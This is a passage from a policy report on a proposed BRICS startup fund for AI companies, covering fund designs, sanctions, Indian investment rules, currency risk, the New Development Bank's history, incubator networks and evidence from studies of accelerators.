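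Now suppose the same $100 million goes into a fund of funds whose manager charges 0.5% a year for ten years, or $5 million. The remaining $95 million goes to venture funds, which must each raise two private dollars for every public dollar. They raise $190 million, bringing their total to $285 million. Their managers also charge 2% a year for ten years, or $57 million, which leaves $228 million for startups.

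| Invented example, in millions of dollars | Pooled fund | Fund of funds with private matching |
|---|---|---|
| Public contributions | 100 | 100 |
| Fees at the upper level | 0 | 5 |
| Private money | 0 | 190 |
| Fees of the managers who pick startups | 20 | 57 |
| Left for startups | 80 | 228 |

Whether the fund of funds is almost three times as good as the pooled fund depends on what the private investors would have done without it. If they would have put all $190 million into similar startups anyway, the governments have added only their own $95 million less a fifth in fees, or $76 million, slightly worse than the pooled fund. If half the private money is new, the scheme adds $152 million. Economists call this added investment "additionality". It is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what would have been invested without the fund, and governments that want to show a success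 have an incentive to claim credit for all the private money.

Private matching also shifts the money further towards the larger markets, where investors can expect to sell their shares later. Members could offer more public money per private dollar for investments in the poorest countries, but the total raised would then be smaller.

The pooled fund would be small for a group of eleven countries, backing eighty companies over its whole life, or about seven per country. If AI, one of Azevedo's five fields, received a fifth of the first investments, 16 AI companies would share $8 million. They would have to pay for staff and data as well as computing, and the price of computing would determine what they could attempt. The money could finance useful applications in several countries, such as crop advice in Amharic or software for Brazilian clinics. It could give AI resources to only a tiny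 fraction of the people who lack them, though a company that succeeded might reach many customers.

### Sanctions

Two BRICS members, Russia and Iran, are under heavy Western sanctions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and the European Union cut much of its financial system off from theirs. That February the United States also sanctioned the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investor that would otherwise be a natural contributor to the startup fund. The New Development Bank put new transactions in Russia on hold in March 2022. American measures against Iran include secondary sanctions, which can penalize foreign companies for doing business there.

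Suppose a sanctioned Russian state body wants to pay $10 million into a pooled fund in Mumbai. Banks settle most dollar payments through accounts in the United States, so the dollars may never arrive. If the money comes in rupees, the fund's bank may still refuse it to protect its American business. An American pension fund considering investing alongside the Russian body will probably withdraw. American sanctions automatically extend to a company if sanctioned parties own at least half of it, so a 10% Russian share would not by itself trigger that rule. But checking is expensive and the penalties are large, so banks and investors often avoid even much smaller links to sanctioned parties.

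This would hurt AI startups more than most companies, because many of them rent computing from American cloud providers, use American models and hope to raise money from American investors. A founder in Bengaluru might turn down $500,000 from a fund with a Russian state shareholder if accepting it could complicate her next investment round.

Supporters of the fund have a fairly good answer to the sanctions problem, because contributions are voluntary and members can choose coordinated national funds. Russian and Iranian agencies appeared in the 2025 innovation call alongside Indian and Brazilian ones. If each government funds only its own companies, Russian public money does not have to enter an Indian startup. The scheme could then operate, although joint projects could still raise problems over technology transfers and a Russian company would have no access to foreign capital. Members could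 also start a pooled fund without Russia and Iran. That might be legally simple but would be politically difficult, since the leaders had just jointly condemned such sanctions.

### India's rules on Chinese money

India wants the fund more than any other member does, and China has far more capital to offer than most members, but Indian rules make it hard for Chinese money to reach Indian startups.

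In April 2020 India began to require government approval for any direct investment from a country with which it shares a land border, or from an investor whose ultimate owner is in such a country. The government said this was to prevent opportunistic takeovers during the pandemic. A deadly border clash with China two months later hardened Indian policy. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had been among the biggest backers of Indian startups, including the payments company Paytm, but new Chinese investment fell sharply. The rule also caused trouble for international venture funds with small Chinese investors, because the government had not specified how large a Chinese share had to be to require approval.

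The Indian cabinet relaxed the rule in March 2026. An investor can now use the ordinary route, which needs no prior approval in most sectors, if owners from neighbouring countries hold no more than 10% of it and do not control it. The cabinet also set a 60-day limit for decisions on investments in certain kinds of manufacturing, which include electronic components but not AI software. Investors with a larger Chinese share still needed approval under the March rules.

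A pooled fund with $30 million of Chinese money out of $100 million would therefore be well over the limit if its founders registered it as an ordinary company. But in December 2020 India exempted multilateral banks and funds of which it is a member. It does not treat them as belonging to any one country, or treat any country as the owner of their investments. A BRICS fund set up by formal agreement among governments, with India as a member, would have a strong claim to this exemption, while a private fund with a BRICS label would not.

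This complicates the case for starting informally, because a lighter structure is easier to launch but less likely to qualify for the exemption that would let Chinese contributions reach Indian companies. A formal agreement would take longer and require India to accept a channel for Chinese state money into young technology firms, including ones that hold sensitive data. Indian officials who spent six years controlling such investment may not want such a channel.

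### Moving money between currencies

Contributors must be able to send money into the fund, and investors must eventually be able to take money out. Several members restrict one or both. China controls how much capital companies and residents can send abroad. India allows fairly free payments for trade but regulates many cross-border investments. Russia has faced the problem as a holder of another member's currency. In May 2023 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the country had accumulated billions of rupees in Indian banks and could not use them. The rupees had built up because Russia was selling India a lot of oil and buying much less in return.

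Exchange rates can also erase the return on a successful investment. A dollar bought about 16 Egyptian pounds at the start of 2022 and nearly 50 by the spring of 2024. A Cairo startup had to triple its value in pounds over that period for a dollar investor to break even. Many good companies do not grow that fast, so a manager accountable for dollar returns has a reason to avoid Egypt altogether.

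Members could reduce exchange risk by keeping separate accounts in local currencies, so that Egyptian pounds finance Egyptian companies. This works best for salaries and rent, and less well for an AI company that pays a foreign cloud provider in dollars, because the company then carries the exchange risk that the fund has avoided.

### Unequal venture markets

The consulting firm Bain & Company put venture investment in India in 2024 at about $14 billion. Startups in Egypt have raised a few hundred million dollars in a typical recent year, and those in Ethiopia much less. Investors in Ethiopia also have few ways to sell their stakes. The country's stock exchange opened only in January 2025, and young technology companies can't expect to find many buyers there for some time.

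A manager who looks only at expected profit will therefore invest mostly in the larger markets, where $80 million makes little difference to the total. The same sum could change the Ethiopian market, though the supply of fundable companies might not grow fast enough to keep up. Reserving a share for smaller markets would help if the reserve also paid for training founders and local fund managers. The returns would probably be lower, and contributors should know this from the start. If they want both commercial profits and wide access to AI, the manager will find it easier to satisfy them on profits, which are much simpler to measure.

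### Reactions in Brazil and elsewhere

Azevedo makes the most developed case for the fund among the early reactions. He argues that large venture funds have grown cautious and are concentrating on developed markets, while companies in emerging economies still depend on the established investment centres to grow. A BRICS fund would give these companies another source of money. He expects Brazil to benefit because it is Latin America's largest startup hub, with strong companies in finance, farming and health. He thinks the fund would be especially useful to firms that want to sell in other emerging markets.

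That last point is the strongest part of his argument. An investor with partners in Delhi and Jakarta could help a Brazilian farm-software company find customers there, while a fund in California might not try. His broader claim needs qualifying, since China and India have large venture markets and state investors from the Gulf already buy stakes in Indian and Brazilian companies. The fund would have to reach founders whom these investors overlook, because joining deals that Abu Dhabi's funds were ready to make anyway would add little beyond BRICS branding and another set of fees.

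Bahia Notícias was more reserved, writing that small Brazilian businesses might find openings in other members' markets but that the benefits would depend on whether governments carried out the programmes and companies formed partnerships.

In India, industry figures welcomed the summit's general direction. Gopal Jain, head of the investment firm Gaja Capital, told Business Standard that India could build AI platforms relevant to the wider Global South, as it had done with digital public infrastructure, the government-backed systems for identity and payments. In the quoted remarks, he discussed AI and India's advantages as a place to build it, but did not assess the fund or offer to invest in it.

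Russian state media carried Modi's sentence prominently, but RIA Novosti and Vesti reported no Russian contribution. Moscow has been promoting its own investment vehicle, and in June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov confirmed that members were working on a BRICS investment platform, according to BISEP's *Ryabkov*. Two joint investment proposals in one year may compete for the same officials and money. The finance ministries of China and the UAE, whose reactions would matter most, do not appear to have commented publicly on the fund.

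### The fund in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no member appears to have pledged money to the fund or named a manager. No size, legal seat or opening date appears to have been published either. Officials may be working on these in private, as they usually do after a summit, but startups cannot currently apply to the fund.

Business interest in BRICS markets has continued. On 20 November Sameep Shastri, chairman of the BRICS Chamber of Commerce and Industry, said these markets offer Indian startups scale, diversity and demand, and he stressed collaboration among governments (BISEP's *Indian Startups Eye Growth in BRICS+ Markets, Says BRICS CCI Chairman*). Some companies will pursue customers there without a joint fund.

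China takes over as chair in January. It may let the Indian initiative fade, or it may adopt the fund and offer to pay for part of it, in which case India would have to decide how much Chinese money it wants in its startups. The easiest serious step would be for members to give a working group written terms of reference, with a deadline for choosing a design and a request for indicative pledges. Officials could do that in a few weeks, and the pledges would show which governments are willing to pay.

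## How earlier BRICS financing proposals fared

At an earlier New Delhi summit, in March 2012, the BRICS leaders said they had considered the possibility of a new development bank. That wording was no stronger than what they agreed about the startup fund in 2026, yet the bank opened in 2015, so a proposal can succeed despite weak initial wording. But three newer proposals, for investment guarantees, an investment platform and a grain exchange, have moved more slowly, and the startup fund currently looks more like them than like the bank.

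### From a feasibility study to an open bank

India promoted the bank in 2012, as it promotes the fund now. The leaders told their finance ministers to study whether the bank was feasible, set up a joint working group and report back by the next summit, a year later. The ministers in charge of the study also had influence over the budgets that would pay for the bank. In their 2026 sentence on the startup fund, the leaders did not assign the work to any particular ministry.

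The finance ministers reported on time, and in Durban in March 2013 the leaders agreed to establish the bank, but did not say how much each country would pay. That September, meeting alongside the G20 in St Petersburg, they settled on $50 billion of initial capital. They signed the agreement in Fortaleza, Brazil, on 15 July 2014. It took effect in July 2015, once all five countries had ratified it, and the bank opened in Shanghai the same month. Its first loans followed in April 2016.

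The preamble to the *Agreement on the New Development Bank* traces the decision to establish the bank to the 2012 summit, where BRICS leaders had only ordered a study. If members ever sign an agreement on a startup fund, they may well date the decision to create it to September 2026, even if they actually make it later.

### What each founder paid and how they vote

Each founder subscribed $10 billion, but only $2 billion of that was cash. The other $8 billion is callable capital, which the founder promises to pay if the bank cannot meet its debts. This promise reassures investors in the bank's bonds without requiring governments to hand over the money up front. The founders also spread the cash over seven instalments, rising from $150 million to $350 million, with the last due six and a half years after the agreement took effect. A bank with $50 billion in subscribed capital thus cost each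 government at most $350 million in any one year. The founders have since paid in full, although Brazil fell behind on an instalment in 2021.

Votes in the New Development Bank are proportional to subscribed shares, and the five founders have equal votes because they hold equal shares. In 2014, China's economy was larger than those of the other four combined, but China has the same number of votes as South Africa. A member that pays late loses part of its voting power until it catches up.

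A simple majority decides most questions at the New Development Bank. Admitting a new member or raising the capital takes a "special majority" of four of the five founders and two thirds of all votes. No founder has a veto, unlike at a BRICS summit. Newer members have little voting power because the founders must keep at least 55% of the votes and no other country may hold more than 7%. The founders together still hold more than 90% of the votes, according to doc.surf's *new development bank*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry.

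Equal shares were a large concession by China, which could easily have paid more and asked for more votes. In return it got the headquarters. India got the first president, Russia the first chair of the board of governors, Brazil the first chair of the board of directors, and South Africa the first regional office. Each government could therefore show its public something specific for its $2 billion and expect loans for its own roads and power lines. They also shared a grievance about the International Monetary Fund, which had agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies more votes, a reform the US Congress held up until the end of 2015.

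This bargain would be hard to copy for a startup fund with eleven members. If they paid equal shares, each share would be limited to what the poorest member could afford. At a hypothetical $5 million each, the fund would have $55 million, which China or the UAE could easily provide alone. If the richer members paid more, China might end up with the most votes, which India would be reluctant to accept.

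### What the bank finances

By its tenth anniversary in 2025, the New Development Bank had approved about 120 projects worth some $40 billion. Transport is the largest sector, and the bank also lends for clean energy, water and sanitation. It approved about $9 billion in emergency loans during the pandemic. Most of its lending goes to governments or large companies that can repay on a schedule.

Digital infrastructure is a small part of the portfolio. In 2021 the bank approved a $300 million loan for a Russian telecoms operator to expand its mobile network and cloud services. More recently it agreed to lend Brazil about $320 million for a public "smart hospital" in São Paulo that is to use AI in emergency care. The hospital could bring AI to many patients who would never pay for it themselves. But the Brazilian state is the borrower, so a small software company would benefit only if the hospital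 bought its product.

The closest precedent for the startup fund is the New Development Bank's $100 million investment in an Indian fund of funds, made around the start of 2021 through the National Investment and Infrastructure Fund. The Indian government and two other development banks also invested. The fund of funds does not specialise in startups, though, and the bank does not appear to have a programme for AI companies.

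The leaders in New Delhi nevertheless want the bank to do more. They said it was entering a second "golden" decade and supported its growing role in development and modernisation, according to RIA Novosti. They also again supported admitting more members, Xinhua reported. They had said nearly the same in Rio a year earlier. In May, the foreign ministers had also asked for faster handling of applications from BRICS countries, according to TASS's *BRICS foreign ministers support expansion of membership in New Development Bank* (2026).

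### Whether it could manage a startup fund

The bank's mandate would probably allow a startup fund. Its founders authorised it to buy shares in companies as well as lend, and to set up or administer "Special Funds" that serve its purpose. The governors, who are ministers of the member countries, can create such a fund with two thirds of the total votes. Each founder has at least 18%, so it would take only two of the five to block one.

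A special fund would keep the money separate from the bank's ordinary capital. The bank could not use that capital to cover losses even if half the startups failed, so bondholders would have little reason to worry. Any member could choose to contribute, which fits the voluntary approach that the leaders favour. Because the bank is multilateral and India is a member, it would also have a good claim to the exemption from India's rules on Chinese investment.

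The main legal doubt is whether startups fit the bank's purpose of financing infrastructure and sustainable development projects. A company that detects crop disease from photographs would fit easily, unlike one that writes advertising copy. A fund that had to justify every investment as sustainable development might turn away ordinary business software companies that could earn good returns. The directors settle questions of interpretation, so they could read the purpose broadly if enough members wanted them to.

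For AI companies, the bank's purchasing rules could matter more. Its money, including its special funds, can normally pay only for goods and services from member countries, and the United States is not a member. A startup in Nairobi or Bengaluru that planned to spend its investment on American cloud computing would need the directors to make an exception, which they can do only in "special circumstances". The directors might grant a general exception for computing, or the startup could rent from a Chinese or Indian provider. Without an exception, the rule would push startups towards Chinese hardware and cloud services, which would probably concern Indian officials.

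Another problem is that BRICS and the bank have only some members in common. Doc.surf's list shows that Ethiopia joined the bank in 2025 and that Egypt and the UAE are also members, but it does not include Iran or Indonesia. The bank normally invests only in borrowing member countries, so an Indonesian startup would need special approval from the directors. Any member can also block financing in its own territory.

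The bank's caution may be another obstacle. In 2025 Modi wanted it to invest only in projects that were necessary, had long-term benefits and would maintain its credibility, according to New India Samachar (2025). The bank has spent a decade building its reputation with bond investors and may not want to be associated with a string of failed startups, even if the special fund's accounts are separate. Hiring an outside venture firm to run the fund would address the shortage of expertise but only part of the reputational risk.

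### Guarantees, an investment platform and a grain exchange

| Proposal | First backing | Rio, July 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee facility | Leaders' declaration, Rio, July 2025 | Discussions have "commenced"; guidelines agreed for a pilot | No guarantee announced |
| New investment platform | Vladimir Putin, Kazan, October 2024 | "Constructive discussions" on the concept; officials to build consensus | Putin still describes what it would do |
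| Grain exchange | Putin, March 2024; leaders' declaration, Kazan, October 2024 | Further work on the initiative is important | Further work is important; more discussion welcome |

The guarantee facility has the most practical design. Suppose a commercial bank would lend $50 million to a data centre in Cairo only at a high interest rate, because it doubts it will be repaid. If the New Development Bank guarantees half of any loss, the lender can lose no more than $25 million and may accept a lower rate. The New Development Bank pays only if the borrower defaults.

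In the *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), BRICS leaders agreed to pilot the guarantee facility inside the New Development Bank, for the bank's own members and without new capital. They expected a progress report at the 2026 summit. This should have been easy by BRICS standards, because no government would have to ratify a treaty or find money in its budget. As of early December 2026, the bank does not appear to have announced any guarantee under the pilot, and it is unclear whether the leaders received their report, though officials may be making progress in private. The facility could help to finance computing centres, which borrow heavily, but it would do little for a startup that has no loans to guarantee.

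Russia proposed the investment platform when it hosted the Kazan summit in 2024. In Rio the leaders asked finance ministries and central banks to keep working at a technical level to "build consensus" on it, which implies that they had not yet agreed. Putin was still explaining the concept at the New Delhi summit on 13 September 2026, almost two years after Kazan. He said the platform would use digital assets, among other financial technologies, to attract long-term capital to BRICS countries and their partners, RIA Novosti reported.

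Russia needs such a platform more than anyone else, but sanctions make other members' banks wary of joining it. That probably explains much of the delay, although officials would also have to agree on what the digital assets are and which courts would enforce claims to them.

Russian exporters suggested the grain exchange, and Putin endorsed it in March 2024. An exchange lets buyers and sellers trade under standard contracts. It needs agreed grades of wheat, approved warehouses and a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and pays if one of them defaults. The leaders welcomed the initiative at Kazan. Their wording in New Delhi, as quoted by RIA Novosti, was longer but no firmer. They recognised the importance of developing the exchange and welcomed more discussion of how it would work and of extending it to other farm products.

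Members' interests also differ on wheat. Russia, the world's largest exporter, wants more influence over prices, while Egypt, one of the largest importers, wants them low. India banned most wheat exports in 2022 to protect its own consumers. A grain exchange could still suit all of them by cutting out intermediaries, but nobody has yet shown Egypt how much it would save.

### Why the bank succeeded and what that implies for the fund

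A responsible ministry and a deadline helped the bank, but they do not fully explain its success. Finance ministries have worked on the investment platform since at least 2025, and the guarantee facility had a date for its report. Each of the bank's founding members knew what it would pay and what it would get, and none of the newer proposals offers that. The bank also needed agreement from only five governments. Each additional member makes such an agreement harder to reach, and Iran's membership brings another set of sanctions.

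Like the platform and the exchange, the fund has an enthusiastic sponsor, in this case India. It is less clear how Brazil, Egypt or the UAE would gain more from the fund than from spending the same money at home. One answer could be the European Space Agency's rule of geographic return, under which companies in each member state receive contracts roughly in proportion to that state's contribution.

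Even a signed agreement does not guarantee that money will flow. The leaders signed the $100 billion reserve arrangement on the same day as the bank agreement, and China promised $41 billion and South Africa $5 billion. No member has drawn on it. According to Xinhua, the leaders in New Delhi were looking forward to its ninth test run and to discussions on admitting new members. The foreign ministers had said in May that newcomers would join voluntarily, according to News On AIR's *BRICS members reiterate commitment to promote accountable international & multilateral system* (2026). Because a reserve is meant for emergencies, its lack of use may simply mean that members had better options, but that would not excuse a startup fund that made no investments.

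There are too few cases to support a percentage forecast. The bank and the reserve arrangement came out of the same negotiation, so they barely count as two successes. The newer proposals have also had little time, and it is too early to call a guarantee facility first announced in July 2025 a failure. The grain exchange is a fairer comparison. It has no agreement two years after the leaders first endorsed it, whereas the bank had a signed one a little over two years after a study was ordered.

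India's older proposal for a BRICS credit rating agency is a more discouraging precedent. At the 2016 summit in Goa, which India hosted, the leaders welcomed experts' work on a possible agency to assess how likely governments and companies were to repay their debts. Ten years later, no such agency appears to have opened. India's position then was much like its position on startups now. It held the chair, had a plausible complaint about Western rating agencies and had a sentence about the proposal in the declaration.

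Given this record, a jointly capitalised fund is unlikely to open in 2027. The most useful early sign would be an instruction from the leaders to their finance ministers at the 2027 summit in China, with a date for a report and a method for dividing the cost. The bank opened three years and four months after reaching that stage. At that pace, a startup fund would open in late 2030 or early 2031. A few willing members could start a small pilot much sooner.

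## The incubator network and other startup platforms

A joint fund may not open before 2030, but low-cost measures could help founders sooner. BRICS members have a network to link incubators, a website, a forum, an online platform for young founders and a shared research repository. Only the website and the forum had clearly begun operating before the New Delhi summit.

### The Incubator Network

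The BRICS Incubator Network is supposed to link incubators in the member countries with each other and with national "nodal agencies", the government bodies that coordinate startup policy. According to Business Standard, it is meant to help companies enter other members' markets and to encourage entrepreneurship based on innovation.

Through such a network, a founder's home incubator could recommend her to one abroad, which might give her a desk for a few weeks, explain the local rules and introduce her to customers and partners. Hosting her would cost little because the incubators already have buildings and staff, but somebody would have to pay for her flight and her mentor's time. A Bengaluru incubator with a queue of Indian applicants also has little reason to take in an Ethiopian company without payment.

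It is unclear who runs the network. In May, India's foreign minister named it among the initiatives of India's year as chair (Jaishankar, 2026, *Statement by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar on BRICS@20*). In September the leaders welcomed its "establishment", but the next day Bahia Notícias still described what the network should do in future. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published a list of participating incubators, a budget or a way to apply.

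BRICS has also tried to build such a network before. In 2019 the leaders of its then five members promoted the iBRICS Network at their summit in Brasília. CGTN's *Brasilia Declaration stresses to build 'iBRICS Network'* (2019) quoted a Brazilian political analyst, Mauricio Santoro, who expected it to create more incubators where founders could find investors and professional help. The BRICS innovation plan for 2025 to 2030 describes two services that such a network should offer. "Cross-incubation" gives companies in one country's incubators and science parks access to those in another, and "soft landing" helps high-tech companies set up abroad.

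The new network would need to provide almost exactly these services, and in 2024 science ministers still wanted iBRICS developed further. The new network may do better, especially if industry ministries give it staff, but founders should wait until it names a contact person before making plans around it.

### China's incubation park in Xiamen

China already hosts a working BRICS incubation park in Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province. President Xi Jinping announced the park at the 2023 summit in Johannesburg. In its first two years, its managers set up basic services, incubation, scientific cooperation and technology transfer, according to TV BRICS's *China discusses scientific and technological cooperation among BRICS countries*.

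The park has also launched an accelerator, a short and intensive training programme, for startups that want to expand across borders. China Services Info's *Xiamen becomes BRICS hub for science and innovation collaboration* reports that the park plans a BRICS incubation fund with an initial 50 million yuan (about $7.1 million), enough to give 100 companies about $70,000 each. It is unclear whether the fund has made any investments, or how many foreign companies have found Chinese customers through the park.

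The day before the New Delhi summit, China's state radio, CRI, promoted cross-border incubation as a new path for BRICS cooperation in *Incubazione tecnologica transfrontaliera* (2026). Two months later, on 11 November, about 100 young innovators and founders from BRICS countries met in Xiamen. Their week in Fujian included factory visits and sessions to match projects with partners, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). At the meeting, Fuad Gena Bune, president of the Ethiopian Youth Council, called for joint research and more innovation-based entrepreneurship.

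After China takes the chair in January, it may well try to build the incubator network around Xiamen. Founders would benefit if the Xiamen park and Indian incubators joined the same network, because they could compare two large markets through one application. A network without the Xiamen park, the only purpose-built BRICS incubator, would lack credibility, though India might worry about China taking over its initiative.

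### The Startup Forum and the Knowledge Hub

India announced the BRICS Startup Forum in 2021. Outlook India's *India to launch BRICS startup forum to facilitate collaborations among entrepreneurs* reported that in 2023 India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told the other industry ministers that India would launch the forum "this year". The forum first met on 31 January 2025, online.

The session was mainly for officials. Startup India's *Tentative Agenda for BRICS Startup Forum 2025* (2025) set aside an hour for speeches by ministers from ten countries, all still to be confirmed, and ten minutes for the launch of the BRICS Startup Knowledge Hub. In its concept note, Startup India had asked each country to nominate ten startups for a virtual showcase, but the agenda had no slot for them.

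The Knowledge Hub, the shared website that Startup India proposed for founders and investors, is free and open to anyone. Founders could use it to start learning about startups in a country they don't know. The page for Ethiopia, for example, lists three incubators, including Iceaddis, and more than 1,800 startups in the country.

The numbers on the Startup India pages need checking. In November 2025 the pages gave Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates exactly the same figures, 37,400 startups and 11 unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion), although Indonesia has about 25 times as many people. They listed more than 31,900 startups for South Africa in one line and just over 600 in another. The Brazilian list of innovation agencies and incubators included Gupy, a recruitment software company, and Loft, a property company.

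These mistakes partly reflect how the site works. India provides the website, but under the concept note each country's page depends on what its government submits. Four months after the launch, India was still inviting all members to contribute policies and examples of good practice, according to Millennium Post's *India calls on BRICS members to increase cooperation in startups*. Startup India does not appear to have published figures for visitors, introductions or deals.

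The leaders said in September that they appreciated the "strengthening" of both the hub and the forum. The concept note asked every government to nominate up to two officials as points of contact. The most useful improvement would be for the hub to publish a working email address for each country and for someone to answer messages within a week, which would help founders more than additional statistics.

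### The Youth Startup Platform and the research repository

The BRICS Youth Startup Platform is also virtual. Young scientists and innovators would use it to meet and arrange voluntary exchanges, Business Standard reports. It came out of a year of youth diplomacy. Officials held a two-day meeting on youth entrepreneurship in Indore in May, Asianet Newsable reported in *BRICS Youth Entrepreneurship Meeting concludes successfully in Indore*. Youth ministers adopted a joint statement with ten priorities in Visakhapatnam on 22 August, according to IMPRI.

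The leaders want the platform to be aligned with the proposed startup fund, which could mean that the fund would look for applicants there or that young founders would get training before they applied. Neither can happen until the fund exists, and in the meantime the platform has to compete with LinkedIn and WhatsApp, where founders already have their contacts. It might still attract users if the organisers checked members' identities and arranged regular meetings on narrow subjects, such as speech recognition for African languages. No opening date or number of users appears to be public.

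The research repository could matter more for AI, depending on what goes into it. (It is separate from Modi's proposed repository for tracking BRICS decisions.) Labelled data would be much more valuable than a collection of published papers, many of which are already free online. For example, a company building a medical assistant for Ethiopia needs recordings of people describing symptoms in Amharic, with accurate transcripts and a licence that allows commercial use.

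In 2025 the BRICS science ministers welcomed proposals from their working group on high-performance computing and AI, including one called "BRICS Storage and Data Sharing", according to the BRICS text. Before sharing data, universities would still have to clean it, remove personal details and agree on licences. That takes months of dull work for which researchers seldom get promoted, so the repository will probably need a budget for data preparation if it is to hold more than papers.

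### An Ethiopian company looks for customers in India

Suppose a five-person company in Addis Ababa has built software that detects coffee leaf rust, a fungal disease, from phone photographs. Its founder, Hana, wants to sell it in Karnataka, the southern state that grows most of India's coffee.

She starts with the Knowledge Hub. The page for India lists agriculture among the leading startup sectors and names several government programmes, but it has no information on who buys software for coffee growers. She would learn more from an hour with a search engine or an AI chatbot.

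The Incubator Network could do much more for Hana. If Iceaddis belonged to it, a manager there could ask an agricultural incubator in Bengaluru to introduce her to a growers' cooperative, which might agree to test the software for one season. An Indian mentor could tell her what growers already pay for advice and which languages the app needs. She probably couldn't arrange this through cold emails from Addis Ababa, because the cooperative has no reason to trust a company it has never heard of.

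Hana then needs a visa. A business visa should cover meetings and sales trips, but an engineer of hers who wants to work in Karnataka for the whole season may need an employment visa, which normally requires a minimum salary that few Ethiopian startups could pay. The incubator can write a letter of invitation, but it cannot change the visa rules.

Her software also has to work on Indian plants. It was trained on photographs of Ethiopian leaves, and differences in coffee varieties, light and other diseases could make it much less accurate. She needs perhaps a few thousand photographs from Karnataka, each with an expert's diagnosis. The research repository could provide them if an Indian institute had uploaded a suitable collection. Otherwise the incubator could introduce her to the Central Coffee Research Institute, also in Karnataka. Retraining the model on them would take only a few hours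 on one GPU, so data would be a bigger obstacle for her than compute.

Photographs of leaves raise few privacy problems, but the app also stores growers' names, phone numbers and farm locations. India's 2023 data protection law, which the government is introducing in stages, covers foreign companies that offer services to people in India. It generally lets them send personal data abroad, except to countries the government restricts. Hana could probably comply, but she would need an Indian lawyer. An incubator that offered a few free hours of legal advice would save her a lot of money.

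Getting paid may be harder. Indian growers are used to paying in rupees through UPI, India's instant payment system. To collect the money herself, Hana would probably have to set up an Indian company with a bank account and at least one director who lives in India. She might also need permission from Ethiopia's central bank to send the starting capital.

She could instead let an Indian distributor collect the fees and send her the total. If 500 growers paid $1 a month and each international transfer cost $40, monthly transfers would take 8% of her revenue. Quarterly transfers would reduce that to under 3%, but she would have to wait longer for cash to pay her staff. BRICS members have discussed cheaper cross-border payments for years, and in the *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* in May, they encouraged "the continuation of discussions".

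A Brazilian company would face much the same problems with visas, data and payments, though it could more easily find public money at home for a trial. The network would help both companies mainly by getting them an introduction from someone the customer trusts, but none of the platforms would pay for the season in Karnataka.

### What studies of similar programmes found

No study appears to have measured whether a BRICS startup network improved companies' survival or funding. The closest evidence comes from a programme in Chile and experiments in two BRICS members.

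Start-Up Chile invites founders from around the world to move to Chile for several months. In the years studied, it gave them about $40,000, a workspace and a one-year visa, and took no shares in their companies. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (González-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) compared applicants just above the cut-off for a place with those just below it, who should have been similar in other ways. It found no evidence that money and workspace alone improved companies' performance. A smaller group of companies that also received business training and regular progress meetings did significantly better, including at raising money.

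That is encouraging for a network with little money if its incubators give founders serious attention, but less so for a website or a one-off event. Start-Up Chile also solved the visa problem for its founders, which the BRICS network cannot do.

Survival can be a misleading measure of success. Yu (2020), in *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, compared about 900 companies that had attended accelerators, mostly American, with similar companies that had not. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often. Yu attributes this to the programmes helping founders find out sooner whether an idea is any good. If Hana learned after one season that Indian growers would not pay for her software, her trip would still have saved her a year.

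The best evidence that cheap business networks can help companies comes from China. In *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance* (2018), Cai and Szeidl randomly assigned some of 2,820 young companies in Nanchang to small groups whose managers met every month for a year. The meetings raised companies' revenue by 8.1% on average, and the benefits persisted a year after the meetings ended. Managers also found more business partners and borrowed more. But these managers lived in the same city, shared a language and met in person. A video call between companies in Cairo, Jakarta and São Paulo would probably help less, especially if it took place only once a year.

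In *Exporting and Firm Performance*, Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman (2017) randomly offered some small rug makers in Egypt the chance to fill export orders. Rug makers who received the offer had profits 16 to 26% higher than those who didn't, and the quality of their rugs improved. Rugs are very different from software, but the result suggests that the network's success should be measured by paid orders rather than the number of introductions.

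BRICS could test fairly cheaply whether its own network works, because the main cost would be a follow-up survey. If 200 suitable companies applied for 100 places, the organisers could choose by lottery and compare the two groups' foreign sales and funding two years later. With so few companies, the study could detect a large effect but would miss small ones.

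## GIFT City and the proposed Risk Lab

India also offered to host a BRICS Risk Lab at its GIFT City financial centre. The proposed lab concerns insurance, and published accounts of it mention no role for AI companies or startups. GIFT City is still relevant to them because foreign investors can use funds based there to invest dollars in Indian companies.

### An insurance proposal

BRICS finance ministers and central bank governors discussed the lab in Mumbai on 10 September, two days before the leaders adopted their declaration. According to The Pioneer's *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs* (2026), India wanted the lab to strengthen insurance and reinsurance capacity among the members. Reinsurance is insurance for insurance companies. For example, an insurer that covers 50,000 houses in Odisha against cyclones pays a reinsurer to bear part of the loss if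 one storm damages thousands of them.

The ministers issued a joint statement late that day, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026). In it, they recorded only that interested members supported further discussion of the lab, so some members may not be interested. Business Standard reports that the leaders then welcomed the lab in the New Delhi Declaration, but it paraphrases the sentence. Given the ministers' cautious wording, the leaders more likely welcomed the discussion than the lab itself.

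Neither newspaper reports which risks the lab would study or who would pay for it. India's offer to host suggests it would at least provide the premises. *В БРИКС обсудили построение страховой экосистемы* (2026), from the Russian business news agency Prime, quotes another part of the ministers' statement that may indicate what the lab would do. The ministers wanted a more self-reliant BRICS insurance system to support trade between members. They also welcomed talks on a voluntary centre for the resilience of the insurance sector, where members would share experience, develop common risk models and build specialist skills. The centre may be the Risk Lab under another name or a separate body with a similar purpose.

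A risk model estimates how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. Suppose a port wants $50 million of cyclone cover. If the model estimates a 2% chance of a total loss each year, the average annual loss is $1 million, and the insurer has to charge more than that. If a better model estimated the chance at 1%, the port might pay about half as much. Such models need long records of storms, buildings and claims. These records are patchy in many developing countries, so members could gain from pooling theirs.

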